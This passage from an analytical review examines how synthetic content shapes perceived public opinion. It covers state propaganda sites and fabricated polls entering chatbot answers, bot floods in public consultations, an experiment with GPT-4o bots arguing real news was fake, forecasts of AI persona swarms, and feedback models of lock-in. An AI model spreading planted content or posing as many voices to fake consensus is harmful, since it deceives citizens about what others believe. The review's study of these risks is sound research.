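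In the data from Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda links, but Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Only four answers cited Pravda in support of a false claim. Of the other 30 answers with Pravda links, about two thirds warned that the claims were unverified or connected them to known disinformation. The rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues likewise describe the answers in Latvia as generally factual, although the assistants rarely identified state sources as such.

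Citations can also omit a source that influenced the answer. GDI's researchers found that Claude searched in two ways, one of which left no links, so they had to read the answers to work out where the claims came from. They also tested a list that blocked 191 sites. It cut the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim barely differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, but other pages may well have carried the same claims.

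Citation rates depend on the questions too. NewsGuard analysts asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues in the 2026 US midterm elections, basing the questions on recent coverage by 12 partisan sites that pose as independent local news. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their finding that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited such a site. In 7.7% of answers, such sites were the only sources cited in the answer itself. Left-leaning sites appeared three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts think this may be because the left-leaning sites publish far more. If so, publishing more helps a site get into chatbots' answers, though nobody tested this directly.

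### The Ballot Brief

A website run by one person can become a common source for chatbots' answers about elections. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (October 2026), by Ian Duncan and Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post, investigates the Ballot Brief, an election website that Ben Torres Ezrick runs with the help of AI. According to the passages quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude and an army* (Werdmuller, 2026), ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established non-profit voter guides but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

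Torres Ezrick was previously chief marketing officer of the video service Rumble, which Werdmuller describes as far-right. The quoted passages document errors rather than a political slant. The site credited a senator with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and it merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile. Copilot repeated the error about the senator, so the site affected the content of that answer. However, the 22% and 75% figures are citation rates and do not measure how many other answers contained errors.

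Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank whose website published over half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm created it and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts, reportedly to make chatbots argue for Israel. This is evidence of an intent to influence chatbots, but it doesn't show that their answers changed.

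### Fabricated polls

All the cases so far mainly concern facts or political arguments. ISD's audit comes closest to public opinion, since its questions about how people perceive NATO drew more state sources than most. But ISD only counted the sources and did not assess what the answers said about opinion. Fabricated polls, by contrast, are false claims about what share of voters supports a candidate.

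In August 2026 a previously unknown firm, Median Strategies, admitted making up its poll results. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* describes two of the polls. One gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead over David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley won by half a point. The other put Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass nearly 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman, and Bass cited it as a sign of momentum. Peoples, Thomson-DeVeaux and Sweet (2026), in *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys*, counted at least three fake polls in three states. The 21-year-old behind the firm told the Guardian the aim was to see how easily fake polls could spread.

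No published audit appears to have checked whether chatbots repeated Median's figures, but one found that they quoted a second firm, Wedgewood Polls. Wedgewood published polls on US elections from June 2026 and admitted on 20 October that it had fabricated data. Innovating for the Public Good had been recording how seven AI and search services answered common voter questions about 63 midterm races (*FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, 2026). Of the 151,872 answers, 869 quoted a Wedgewood poll, across 15 of the races. Copilot did so most often, in 298 answers, followed by ChatGPT with 258 and Claude with 147. Gemini did so in 13.

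That is 0.6% of all answers, or about 2.4% of those on the 15 affected races if the answers were spread evenly over the races. Presumably, many of the questions had nothing to do with polls. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers called a Wedgewood poll the latest survey. None of those the group reviewed questioned the pollster.

None of the answers cited Wedgewood's own website, so an audit that searched for links to it would have found nothing. The figures came through poll aggregators, which are websites that collect many firms' results. The answers cited 270toWin in 481 cases and Pollsmax in 465, often alongside others. One invented number could therefore reach a chatbot from several reputable-looking sites, much like the copied reports that misled models in the prompt experiments.

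Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, write that their site had vetted Wedgewood by asking who ran it, confirming that one of the two people named had worked in polling, and reviewing the firm's methods. They exposed the fraud only after examining raw data that Wedgewood had shared. A chatbot that reads a table of results has none of this information.

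The count shows that fake polls entered chatbots' answers, but not how much they changed the chatbots' estimates of majority opinion. A careful forger would keep fake results close to real ones, which would distort the estimates little, but a result like Median's 23-point lead in Wisconsin could distort them a lot. A chatbot that averaged that lead with four real polls showing a tie would report a lead of 4.6 points, and one that quoted only Median's poll would be off by more than 20 points.

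Decision Desk HQ, one of the aggregators, removed 17 Wedgewood polls from its averages after the admission. The published data on chatbot answers end on the day of the admission, so they don't show how quickly the fake figures disappeared from those answers. If chatbots got the figures only through retrieval, they should stop repeating them once every aggregator has deleted the polls. But old copies of the aggregators' tables may still end up in training data, and a later model could then repeat the figures without searching the web.

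## Studies of people: do synthetic crowds and model outputs change perceived consensus?

People may believe a fake poll in a chatbot's answer, or they may encounter synthetic crowds directly in comment threads and public consultations. In both cases, the relevant outcome is a change in second-order beliefs, such as people's estimates of how many others hold a view. Psychologists measured these estimates long before chatbots existed, but most experiments with AI commenters measure other things, such as whether participants can recognise a false news story.

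### One voice that sounds like several

*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) tested whether an opinion seems more popular when one person keeps repeating it. In the first experiment, 177 students read comments in favour of preserving open space, supposedly from a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners. Some students read one comment by Jim, some read three comments by Jim, and some read the same three comments under the names Jim, Mark and John. They then estimated support for preserving open space in the focus group and among the state's homeowners.

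| Comments in favour | Estimated support in the focus group (1 to 7) | Estimated share of all homeowners in favour |
|---|---|---|
| One comment from one person | 4.7 | 57% |
| Three comments from one person | 5.4 | 66% |
| Three comments from three people | 6.2 | 72% |

Jim's repetition raised the estimated share of homeowners by 9 percentage points, about 60% of the 15-point increase from having three separate speakers instead of one. On the experiment's two rating scales, his repetition had 40 to 50% of the effect of the two additional speakers.

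Weaver and colleagues give a much higher figure: across their experiments, one person repeating an opinion was on average 90% as influential as three people. This figure appears to compare the raw estimates, since 66 is about 91% of 72. By the same calculation, Jim was 79% as influential as three people when he spoke only once, so the 90% exaggerates what repetition adds. The effect also varied in size. In an experiment about choosing a new chief executive for the music company Napster, with about 20 students per group, one person repeating an opinion raised estimates of employees' support almost exactly as much as three people did.

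Even obvious copies of a message raised estimates of how many people agreed with it. In another experiment, 305 students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian party who wanted a more moderate policy on reproductive rights. In half the conditions, the page showed the same email three times, as if the software had malfunctioned. Students who saw it once estimated that 38% of party members agreed, and those who saw it three times estimated 44%. The result held among the 271 students who correctly reported that there was only one writer and, if they saw three copies, that the copies were identical.

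The researchers attribute the effect to familiarity. An opinion that comes to mind easily feels like one that many people have expressed. To test this, they measured how quickly students recognised related words, such as "tree", after reading about open space. Students who had read three comments were faster, and faster students gave higher estimates of support. However, controlling for recognition speed reduced the effect of repetition by less than a fifth, so familiarity measured in this way explains little of it.

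Repetition had less effect when people already knew something about the group. In a later experiment, a party member argued for a more moderate stance on abortion, either once or three times in different words. When the party member belonged to the invented Belgian party, repetition raised students' estimates of support from 43% to 63%. When the party member was a Republican, repetition made no significant difference (43% after one comment and 39% after three), presumably because students already knew that most Republicans opposed the idea.

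At Princeton, where students generally opposed creating professional schools such as a law school, researchers showed students comments in favour. Those who answered immediately were not swayed when one person repeated the opinion. Those who first spent about five minutes reading an unrelated science article estimated student support at 4.4 out of 7 after three comments from one person, compared with 3.6 after one comment. Someone who knows roughly what a group thinks may therefore discount a repeated opinion at first, then forget why it seems familiar.

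All the participants were American university students, and several experiments had only 20 to 35 people in each group. Most participants had little personal stake in the subjects they read about. The results are still directly relevant to synthetic crowds, because the researchers asked about other people's opinions rather than the students' own. The condition with three speakers most closely resembles an undetected synthetic crowd.

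A view can also seem more popular without becoming more persuasive. Weaver and colleagues describe a 1981 study by Harkins and Petty in which students read another student's arguments for comprehensive exams. Three arguments from that student changed readers' own opinions no more than one did. Harkins and Petty did not ask readers how many students supported the exams, so the study doesn't show whether perceived support changed.

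### How a minority can look like a majority among friends

People can overestimate support for a view even without repetition. In the *majority illusion*, a minority view looks common to many people because well-connected people hold it.

In an invented network of ten people, Ann and Bob are each friends with the other eight, but not with each other. The other eight form four pairs of friends, so each has three friends: Ann, Bob and a partner. If only Ann and Bob support a bypass, 20% of the network supports it, but the other eight each see support among two thirds of their friends. If instead only two people from different pairs support it, the true share is still 20%, but Ann and Bob each see support from a quarter of their friends, the supporters' partners see it from a third, and everyone else sees none.

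Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, worked out when this happens. Part of the explanation is that people with many friends appear in many other people's surroundings. The share of friendships that lead to a supporter is

P × k₁ / k̄

where P is the share of people who support the view, k₁ is the average number of friends a supporter has, and k̄ is the average for everyone. In the invented network, this is 0.2 × 8/4, or 40%, when Ann and Bob are the supporters, and 0.2 × 3/4, or 15%, when the supporters come from the pairs. The illusion is stronger still when well-connected people are mainly friends with poorly connected ones, as Ann and Bob are.

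In simulated networks of 10,000 people with a few extremely well-connected members, Lerman and colleagues found that 60 to 80% could see a majority of their friends holding a trait that only 5% of the network had. When they gave a trait to 20% of the blogs in a real network of linked political blogs, favouring the best connected, as many as 60 to 70% of all the blogs had a majority of neighbours with it. The effect was weaker among physicists who had written papers together. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks (2024)* gives a smaller example, a karate club with 34 members. If eight particular members held an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 would see it in at least half of their friends.

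These calculations show what people could observe, not what they believe, because the researchers assigned the traits themselves and did not ask anyone to estimate a majority. People may also know that their friends are unusual. But if they rely on their friends to judge what most people think, the number of accounts in a synthetic crowd is a poor measure of its influence, since a few accounts with many followers could mislead more people than thousands that nobody follows. A popular chatbot could be better connected than any person, and models of repeated mutual influence can represent this case.

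### Experiments with AI commenters

In *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, Lu, Lim and Yin (2025) tested whether bots in a comment thread make people worse at judging news. They registered their main measures in advance and recruited 176 Americans, who read political news stories with comments, judged whether each story was real, and said how likely they were to share it.

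A control group saw three human-written comments. A second group saw these plus three comments by GPT-4o bots, and a third saw the original comments with a bot's reply to each. The bots always argued that real stories were fake and fake stories were real.

Both kinds of bot made participants slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They reduced each participant's ability to distinguish real stories from fake ones by more, 0.61 standard deviations for comments and 0.73 for replies. The bots mainly misled people about stories that conflicted with their own politics. They also made people less willing to share real news, especially when the bots posted new comments, but did not significantly change willingness to share fake news.

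The experiment doesn't show that AI-written comments are more influential than human ones, because the groups with bots saw twice as many comments as the control group, and all the additional comments were wrong. In a pilot study, people judging the stories on their own were usually right 50 to 70% of the time. If the human comments were equally accurate, adding three misleading bot comments would halve the share of correct comments to 25–35%. A comparison group that saw three additional misleading comments from people would show whether bot authorship mattered.

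Lu and colleagues suggest that the bots create an illusion of a dominant view, but they did not ask participants what most people thought. Participants may have judged a story differently because they believed others agreed with the bots, or because the bots' arguments convinced them. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction (2026)* studies a more explicit majority. Its participants discuss topics with three AI agents that all oppose them, split two to one in their favour, or gradually change sides. After each round, participants report their own opinion and confidence, but not how many people they think agree.

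*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies (2026)* comes closer to studying perceived support. It places 25 participants on a five-by-five grid, and they are all people, all AIs, or a mix. They start with a slight imbalance of opinion, such as 14 positive statements and 11 negative ones. In each round, participants revise their answer to reflect what the group they have just observed would probably agree with. The researchers do not tell people whether their neighbours are human.

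Comparing people's answers in human and mixed networks could show whether AI neighbours change their impression of a group. But people answer with a statement rather than a percentage, so the method cannot show how large a majority they perceive. Comparing people with AI participants is less straightforward, because the AI participants receive extra information about the experiment and can see the group's opinions while revising their answers.

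### When a website announces the majority view

People who are shown a majority opinion do not necessarily adopt it. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, studied a Reddit community where users judge everyday moral dilemmas. In over 6,000 threads, they compared the comments posted before and after the site revealed the most popular judgment.

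Later commenters usually agreed with the majority on whether to judge positively or negatively, but moved away from its exact judgment. For example, if the majority blamed the person who described the dilemma, later commenters might still blame that person but argue that someone else was at fault too. After the announcement, users also expressed fewer judgments and used more persuasive language. The researchers interpret this as *anti-conformity*, a tendency to diverge from a group's position.

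Another explanation is that different people comment later. Someone who agrees with an announced judgment has little reason to repeat it, while someone who disagrees may want to object. Discussions can also become more detailed over time even if the site announces nothing. The researchers did not randomly hide the majority judgment in some threads, so they can't rule out these explanations. Their results also concern what people write, and a commenter who argues against a majority may know that it exists.

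### Fake crowds in public consultations

A synthetic crowd can imitate public opinion more directly in a public consultation. Officials invite comments on a proposed rule, and politicians, journalists and campaigners may treat the balance of responses as a measure of support.

The largest well-known case is the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In 2021 the New York Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million of more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million, mostly supporting repeal, while one college student used software to submit about 7.7 million against it. The data scientist Jeff Kao had detected some of the deception from the text in 2017, when he identified 1.3 million comments that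 made the same argument in the same order, with interchangeable phrases swapped in at each point.

The two largest groups of fake comments took opposite sides and were nearly equal in size. In the counting formula, synthetic comments that are split almost evenly pull any real majority towards 50%, so they can make a lopsided issue look closely contested.

From October to December 2023, a much simpler fake crowd responded to a British government consultation on smoking and youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. According to the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), 90,835 of the 118,756 responses came from bots. Officials identified them because their data did not fit the path a person would take through the form. Many were also duplicates that arrived at high frequency from a few internet addresses.

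The UK government had disclosed by February 2024 that bots had responded to its consultation on disposable vapes, and a later study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined their effect on the result. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that removing the bot responses reversed the apparent balance of opinion. Bot Mutiny's blog post about the study, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), reports that 81.3% of all responses appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes, but 79.6% of the valid ones supported them.

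The counting formula reproduces this reversal. Bots submitted 76.5% of the responses, and almost none of those supported restrictions. If all the valid respondents answered the question, overall support would be 0.235 × 79.6%, or 18.7%, and 81.3% of responses would not support the restrictions.

This is strong evidence that a fake crowd can reverse the result of a count, but not that it changed anyone's idea of what the public wanted. Officials excluded the bots before publishing the results. The cleaned figure also doesn't show that 79.6% of British adults supported restrictions, because people chose whether to respond. For instance, South West England supplied 16% of the individual responses from England but has 10% of its population.

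Bot Mutiny adds that nearly all the fake responses answered only three multiple-choice questions and contained no written comments. Maani and Gilmore could not identify the senders or independently check the government's classification, because officials withheld the technical data. The Guardian described the bots as AI, but the government called them automated programmes, and submitting the same multiple-choice answers thousands of times doesn't require a language model.

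The lack of text also limits this crowd's effect on a language model, which could learn only from a report of the totals, not from the ticks themselves. But if officials had published 81.3% as the result, that misleading number might have spread through news stories, as fake election polls did.

Language models wrote some of the responses to a 2026 European Union consultation on tobacco rules. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) describes an investigation by two Dutch broadcasters, which analysed more than 65,000 of about 88,000 responses. They classified 22,500 as entirely AI-generated and traced almost all of these to a tool from the tobacco company Philip Morris International. The committee campaigns against smoking, so it is not neutral in the dispute.

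Posters in tobacco shops, emails and advertisements directed customers to the tool. Customers answered a few questions, and the tool then wrote a response in the first person. Only one of the eleven concerns they could choose from favoured stricter rules. The investigators also found at least 50 responses with anti-regulation arguments that the customer had not chosen.

Unlike the British bots, these respondents were mostly real people who chose to send a response, so deleting every AI-written submission would discard the views of some sincere opponents of the rules. But the submissions were not 22,500 independently reasoned opinions, because the company recruited the participants and supplied most of the arguments. A sensible summary would report the number of tool users separately from other responses, and would not treat either group as a representative sample of Europeans.

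Campaigns will be harder to detect if operators combine the British bots' false identities with the varied text of the Philip Morris tool. Checks on timing and internet addresses could still find careless campaigns. Stricter identity checks would stop more of them, but would also make it harder for real people to take part, as an analyst at the think tank Demos warned after the British study.

### What "synthetic consensus" means

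Schroeder and colleagues expect more capable campaigns to do this continuously across social media. Their January 2026 article in *Science* describes "swarms" of AI agents with separate personas that one operator could direct. The agents could join different communities, adapt to replies, test which messages work and remain active for months. Schroeder and colleagues use the term *synthetic consensus* for the resulting impression that most people agree, when many seemingly independent voices serve the same operator.

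They support parts of this account with past events. AI-generated deepfakes appeared during the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India, and operators have created entire fake news outlets. In laboratory studies, language models have changed some deeply held beliefs. These examples show that the necessary tools exist, but none measures whether a swarm has changed people's estimates of majority opinion. The authors note that field experiments on online manipulation have found modest attitude changes, if any.

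The claim that swarms could create an illusion of majority agreement "within days" is a forecast, as is the claim that this could help shift social norms, discourage voting or weaken trust in institutions. In experiments by Weaver and colleagues, three apparent speakers had more influence on perceived support than one, which makes an illusion of agreement plausible. The experiments do not show how many people a swarm would reach, or whether the effect would last when people also talk to friends, see polls and encounter opposing campaigns.

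People can use both evidence and perceived peer norms to update their opinions, so Schroeder and colleagues overstate their case when they write that citizens do so "based on perceived peer norms, not evidence". In the Reddit study, later commenters did not simply repeat an announced majority. A swarm might convince someone that most neighbours support a bypass without convincing them to support it. That false impression could still matter if the person stopped objecting in public or a local politician shared it.

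Public awareness of swarms could also lead people to underestimate how popular a view is, if they dismiss sincere posts as fake. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may mistake real users for bots, and that some operators may welcome being exposed because it spreads distrust. An experiment that measures only whether fake crowds deceive people would miss this effect.

### When a chatbot states the majority view

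None of the experiments described here tests whether a chatbot's claim about majority opinion changes what its user believes about other people. The closest evidence comes from studies that give people true survey results, and these have found mixed effects on behaviour.

In Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most of the young married men they surveyed supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some participants the actual level of support in their group, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%. Months later, the wives of men given this information were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

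Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2025) had less success with climate change. They found that people in 11 countries underestimated how many others believed in human-caused climate change, another example of pluralistic ignorance. Telling them the true figures had almost no effect on climate action, though it may have made them slightly more willing to express their views. One reason for the difference may be that fear of disapproval kept Saudi men from acting on a view they already held, whereas learning that others believe in climate change doesn't make it easier to act.

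A chatbot's claim could have more or less influence than these corrections. Users may trust a chatbot that has answered their other questions well, but a phrase such as "most people agree" contains no number or source they can check. Users who read the phrase while drafting a speech or essay may also not notice that it is a claim about public opinion.

Researchers could test this by asking participants to estimate support for several policies before and after using a chatbot. They could randomly assign people to an accurate figure, a figure that is too high, a vague statement about a majority, or a conversation that doesn't mention public opinion. For the groups that receive a figure, a simple measure of influence is

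w = (e₁ − e₀) / (m − e₀)

where e₀ is the person's first estimate, e₁ is the later one, and m is the chatbot's figure. If someone first estimates that 43% of people would pay to fight climate change, reads that 69% would, and then estimates 56%, w is 13/26, or one half. The group that didn't discuss public opinion would show how much estimates change simply because people answer twice.

The experiment would have to be much larger than those by Weaver and colleagues. If estimates had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, roughly as in those studies, researchers would need around 565 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 3 points in the final estimates. They should also ask participants for their own opinions, to separate perceived support from persuasion, and repeat the questions a week later, when some participants may remember the figure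 but not that it came from a chatbot.

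## Opinion-dynamics theory: what happens when models and people learn from each other

A chatbot's estimate of majority opinion can affect what people believe, their beliefs affect what they write, and later models learn from that writing. No study described here has followed real people through several rounds of this loop. The main guide to what could happen is *opinion dynamics*, the mathematical study of how opinions change when people influence one another. Its results depend heavily on how firmly people hold on to their views.

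### Averaging models and the voter model

In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person's opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At every step, people replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, and each person's weights add up to 1. Suppose Ann starts at 0.2 and Bob at 0.8, and each gives equal weight to both opinions. After one step, both are at 0.5. Under mild conditions, this averaging also brings larger connected groups to complete agreement, which real groups rarely reach.

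Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's 1990 model allows lasting disagreement, because people never entirely let go of a private opinion uᵢ:

xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − a)uᵢ + a Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here *a* is the weight people give to social influence. With *a* = 0.5, Ann and Bob settle at 0.35 and 0.65. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) cites experiments that support this model in small and medium-sized groups, which were far smaller than the audience of a popular chatbot. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a source that describes the model as the only such framework with a consistent series of tests on human subjects.

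Pironti (2018), in *Asymptotic analysis of the Friedkin-Johnsen model*, showed that people who give their private opinions almost no weight nearly agree in the end, but generally on a different value than in DeGroot's model. If Ann gives her private opinion a weight of 1% and Bob gives his 3%, they end up near 0.65 instead of 0.5, because Bob's private opinion has three times the weight of Ann's.

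The *voter model* treats opinions as yes or no. At each step, a random person copies the opinion of a random neighbour. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the group eventually becomes unanimous, and the chance that it settles on yes equals the share who said yes at the start. A view that starts with 30% support therefore has a 30% chance of winning everyone over and a 70% chance of disappearing.

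### What a few stubborn agents can do

*Stubborn agents*, also called zealots, influence others but never change their own opinion. The accounts in a synthetic crowd are stubborn agents, and so is a chatbot that always gives the same answer. In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) worked out the effect of stubborn agents in a fully mixed population, where anyone can copy anyone else.

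Let Z₊ and Z₋ be the numbers of stubborn supporters and opponents, and N₊ and N₋ the numbers of persuadable people currently on each side. Supporters gain a person when a persuadable opponent copies a supporter, which happens at a rate proportional to N₋(N₊ + Z₊). They lose one at a rate proportional to N₊(N₋ + Z₋). The difference is

N₋(N₊ + Z₊) − N₊(N₋ + Z₋) = N₋Z₊ − N₊Z₋

The terms with N₊N₋ cancel, because persuadable people convert one another equally often in both directions. On average, support stops changing when N₋Z₊ = N₊Z₋. Persuadable people are then divided in the same ratio as the stubborn agents, so the share of supporters in the whole population is

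Z₊ / (Z₊ + Z₋)

This result does not depend on the number of ordinary people. Thirty stubborn supporters and ten stubborn opponents lead to average support of 75%, whether they live in a town of 10,000 or a country of 50 million.

The population's size does affect how long this takes. According to the equations of Mobilia and colleagues, forty stubborn agents in the town would close about two thirds of the gap to the long-run average once each person had reconsidered 250 times. In the country, the same forty would need each person to reconsider 1.25 million times, which at once a day would take over 3,000 years. Support also keeps fluctuating around the average. With forty stubborn agents, it would typically be about 7 percentage points away from the average, and with only one on each side, every level of support would be equally likely.

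The result also depends on how agents copy one another. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes nonlinear voter models in which most persuadable agents side with the larger stubborn group only once the number of stubborn agents passes a critical level.

Private conviction weakens stubborn agents far more. In the basic voter model, a single bot with no stubborn opponents would eventually convert everyone, because people have no view of their own to return to. Suppose instead that people who reconsider copy a random voice with probability a and otherwise return to their private opinion. Let p₀ be the share of people who privately support the view, z the stubborn agents' share of all voices, and b the share of stubborn agents who support it. Average support p among ordinary people then settles where

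p = (1 − a)p₀ + a[(1 − z)p + z·b]

Solving for p gives

p = [(1 − a)p₀ + a·z·b] / [1 − a(1 − z)]

If a = 1, this reduces to p = b, the result for stubborn agents above. If a is lower, the result also depends on how many stubborn agents there are relative to ordinary people. With forty supportive bots among a million people, 30% of whom privately support the view, support eventually reaches 100% if a = 1, but only 30.03% if a = 0.9.

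### Adding feedback to the counting formula

The same equation can describe people who learn from a chatbot that learns from them. This version is an illustration and comes from no study. Suppose a model counts texts, so that its majority estimate is m = (1 − s)p + s·b, where s is again the synthetic share of the texts and b the part of those that support the view. People then give the model's estimate a weight of k and their private opinion the remaining weight:

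p′ = (1 − k)p₀ + k·m

The next model learns from texts that reflect the new level of support p′, and so on. The process settles where p′ = p, at

p* = [(1 − k)p₀ + k·s·b] / [1 − k(1 − s)]

The table shows what happens when 30% of people privately support a view and every synthetic text supports it. In the middle columns, a tenth of the texts are synthetic.

| Deference to the model (k) | Actual support | Model's estimate | Synthetic share at which the model's estimate reaches 50% | Synthetic share at which actual support reaches 50% |
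|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 37% | 29% | Impossible |
| 0.2 | 32% | 39% | 24% | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 36% | 43% | 17% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 55% | 7% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 67% | 4% | 4% |

The outcome depends on deference, k. At k = 0.2, the view could not become a real majority, because support would stop at 44% even if every text were fake. At k = 0.8, support would reach one half if a tenth of the texts were fake. About 90% of the change at k = 0.8 would happen within seven rounds, or three and a half years if a new model came out every six months.

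Comparing a model's estimates with surveys could miss this kind of influence. In the table, the gap between the model's estimate and actual support shrinks from 7 points with no deference to 5 points at k = 0.8, because people have moved towards the model. An influential chatbot could therefore look more accurate than one with no influence.

The value of k is how far a chatbot changes perceived support, multiplied by how far that change affects people's own opinions. If users moved their estimate of support halfway towards the chatbot's figure, and their own opinion by a fifth of that change, k would be only 0.1. The formula also assumes that models estimate support by counting texts. If a model's estimate moved only a third as far as counting predicts, support at k = 0.8 would settle at 38% instead of 50%.

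Private opinions can also change over time. The formula holds p₀ fixed, but children who grow up in a society where support has risen may start from the new level. If they do and the campaign continues, support at k = 0.2 would rise by less than 2 points in the first generation but would pass one half after 14 generations. At k = 0.8, it would pass one half in the second generation.

If there is no synthetic text (s = 0), the formula gives p* = p₀ however much people defer, because feedback has nothing to amplify. *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) reports a similar result for a platform that predicts each user's opinion. The platform shows users content that fits its predictions, users talk to their friends, and the platform then retrains on the opinions they express. If its predictions are perfect, and everyone has the same number of friends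 and is equally easy to influence, the average opinion never changes. The differences between people still shrink, and they disappear as people come to rely on the platform alone.

The platform can also carry opinions between people who don't influence each other directly. Wu and colleagues considered a platform that sees only some users' opinions and assumes everyone else holds the average of those. In this model, the observed users' opinions still influence someone who ignores all friends but listens to the platform. A chatbot could similarly carry the opinions of a small group of frequent posters to people who never read their posts.

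Predictions that change what they predict are *performative*. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to 1950s work by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, who showed that a published forecast can still come true if the forecaster allows for its effect. The model in the loop above makes no such allowance and treats people's texts as independent evidence of their opinions, even though its earlier answers helped shape them.

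### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this mistake could leave whole populations permanently confident in false beliefs. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number. The people keep making imperfect measurements and combine them with the AI's current belief. The AI combines all the people's beliefs and sends the result back to them.

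A *trust matrix* records how much weight each participant gives to every other participant's belief. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, and all other entries are zero because the people don't talk to one another. A participant who gives a belief a weight of 1 treats it as being as reliable as its holder claims. With a weight of 0.1, the belief counts as a tenth as much evidence.

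The trouble comes from double counting. Suppose Ann measures 12 and reports this to the AI, and the AI's estimate moves slightly towards 12. Ann mistakes the AI's answer for independent confirmation and becomes more confident. She reports her greater confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone else, and they count it as new evidence too.

Whether this dies out or takes over depends on how much confidence survives one trip around the loop. The AI's confidence reaches N − 1 people, who each count a fraction λ₂ of it, and the AI then counts a fraction λ₁ of what each of them reports. One unit of confidence therefore comes back as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this number is below 1, the echoes fade and the group converges on the truth. If

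(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the echoes grow exponentially while real evidence accumulates only steadily, so later measurements can't correct early errors. With 100 people and equal trust in both directions, the threshold is a trust of just 0.1.

How easily that threshold is exceeded depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each member of a large group less weight. If the AI gave its whole audience the weight of one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to treat the AI's belief as more reliable than the AI itself claimed.

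The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error. It shows that the group will almost certainly not settle on the exact truth, but the group could still come very close. If trust stays the same as the group grows and people's errors are independent, the early errors largely cancel out in a large group. But a synthetic crowd that misled many people at the start would cause shared errors, which do not cancel out.

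Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation with 100 agents, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarised the group's own beliefs. On all four subjects the agents moved to one end of the scale. In the run on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court earlier, opinions started on both sides, averaging near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were around 0.9.

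This shows that agents can move to an extreme when they consult an authority with no knowledge of its own. But the agents were told to consult the authority and how much to trust it, and they received no outside evidence that could have corrected them. The mathematical model doesn't predict the move, so something in the language model's behaviour probably contributed to it.

### Looking for lock-in in real conversations

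Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of almost 838,000 conversations from a year of use. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree by how related they are, and selected the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their diversity score is higher when the concepts come from more distant branches of the tree. If people and models reinforce each other's ideas, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster whenever the WildChat site switches to a model trained on newer human data.

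Over the long run, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users, as predicted, but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers suggest that people may learn to use chatbots in more varied ways, which would work against lock-in.

The switches fit the hypothesis better. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates with usable data. But for the last GPT-3.5 switch, most alternative measures showed no significant change, and one pointed towards greater diversity. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures fell after switches, but only two declines were statistically significant.

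The researchers assume that other influences change gradually, so they take a sudden bend in the trend as evidence of the new model's effect. But a new version can also have different abilities, and people may immediately start using it for different things, which would bend the trend without any feedback between people's beliefs and the model's training. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know why diversity fell and call their evidence preliminary.

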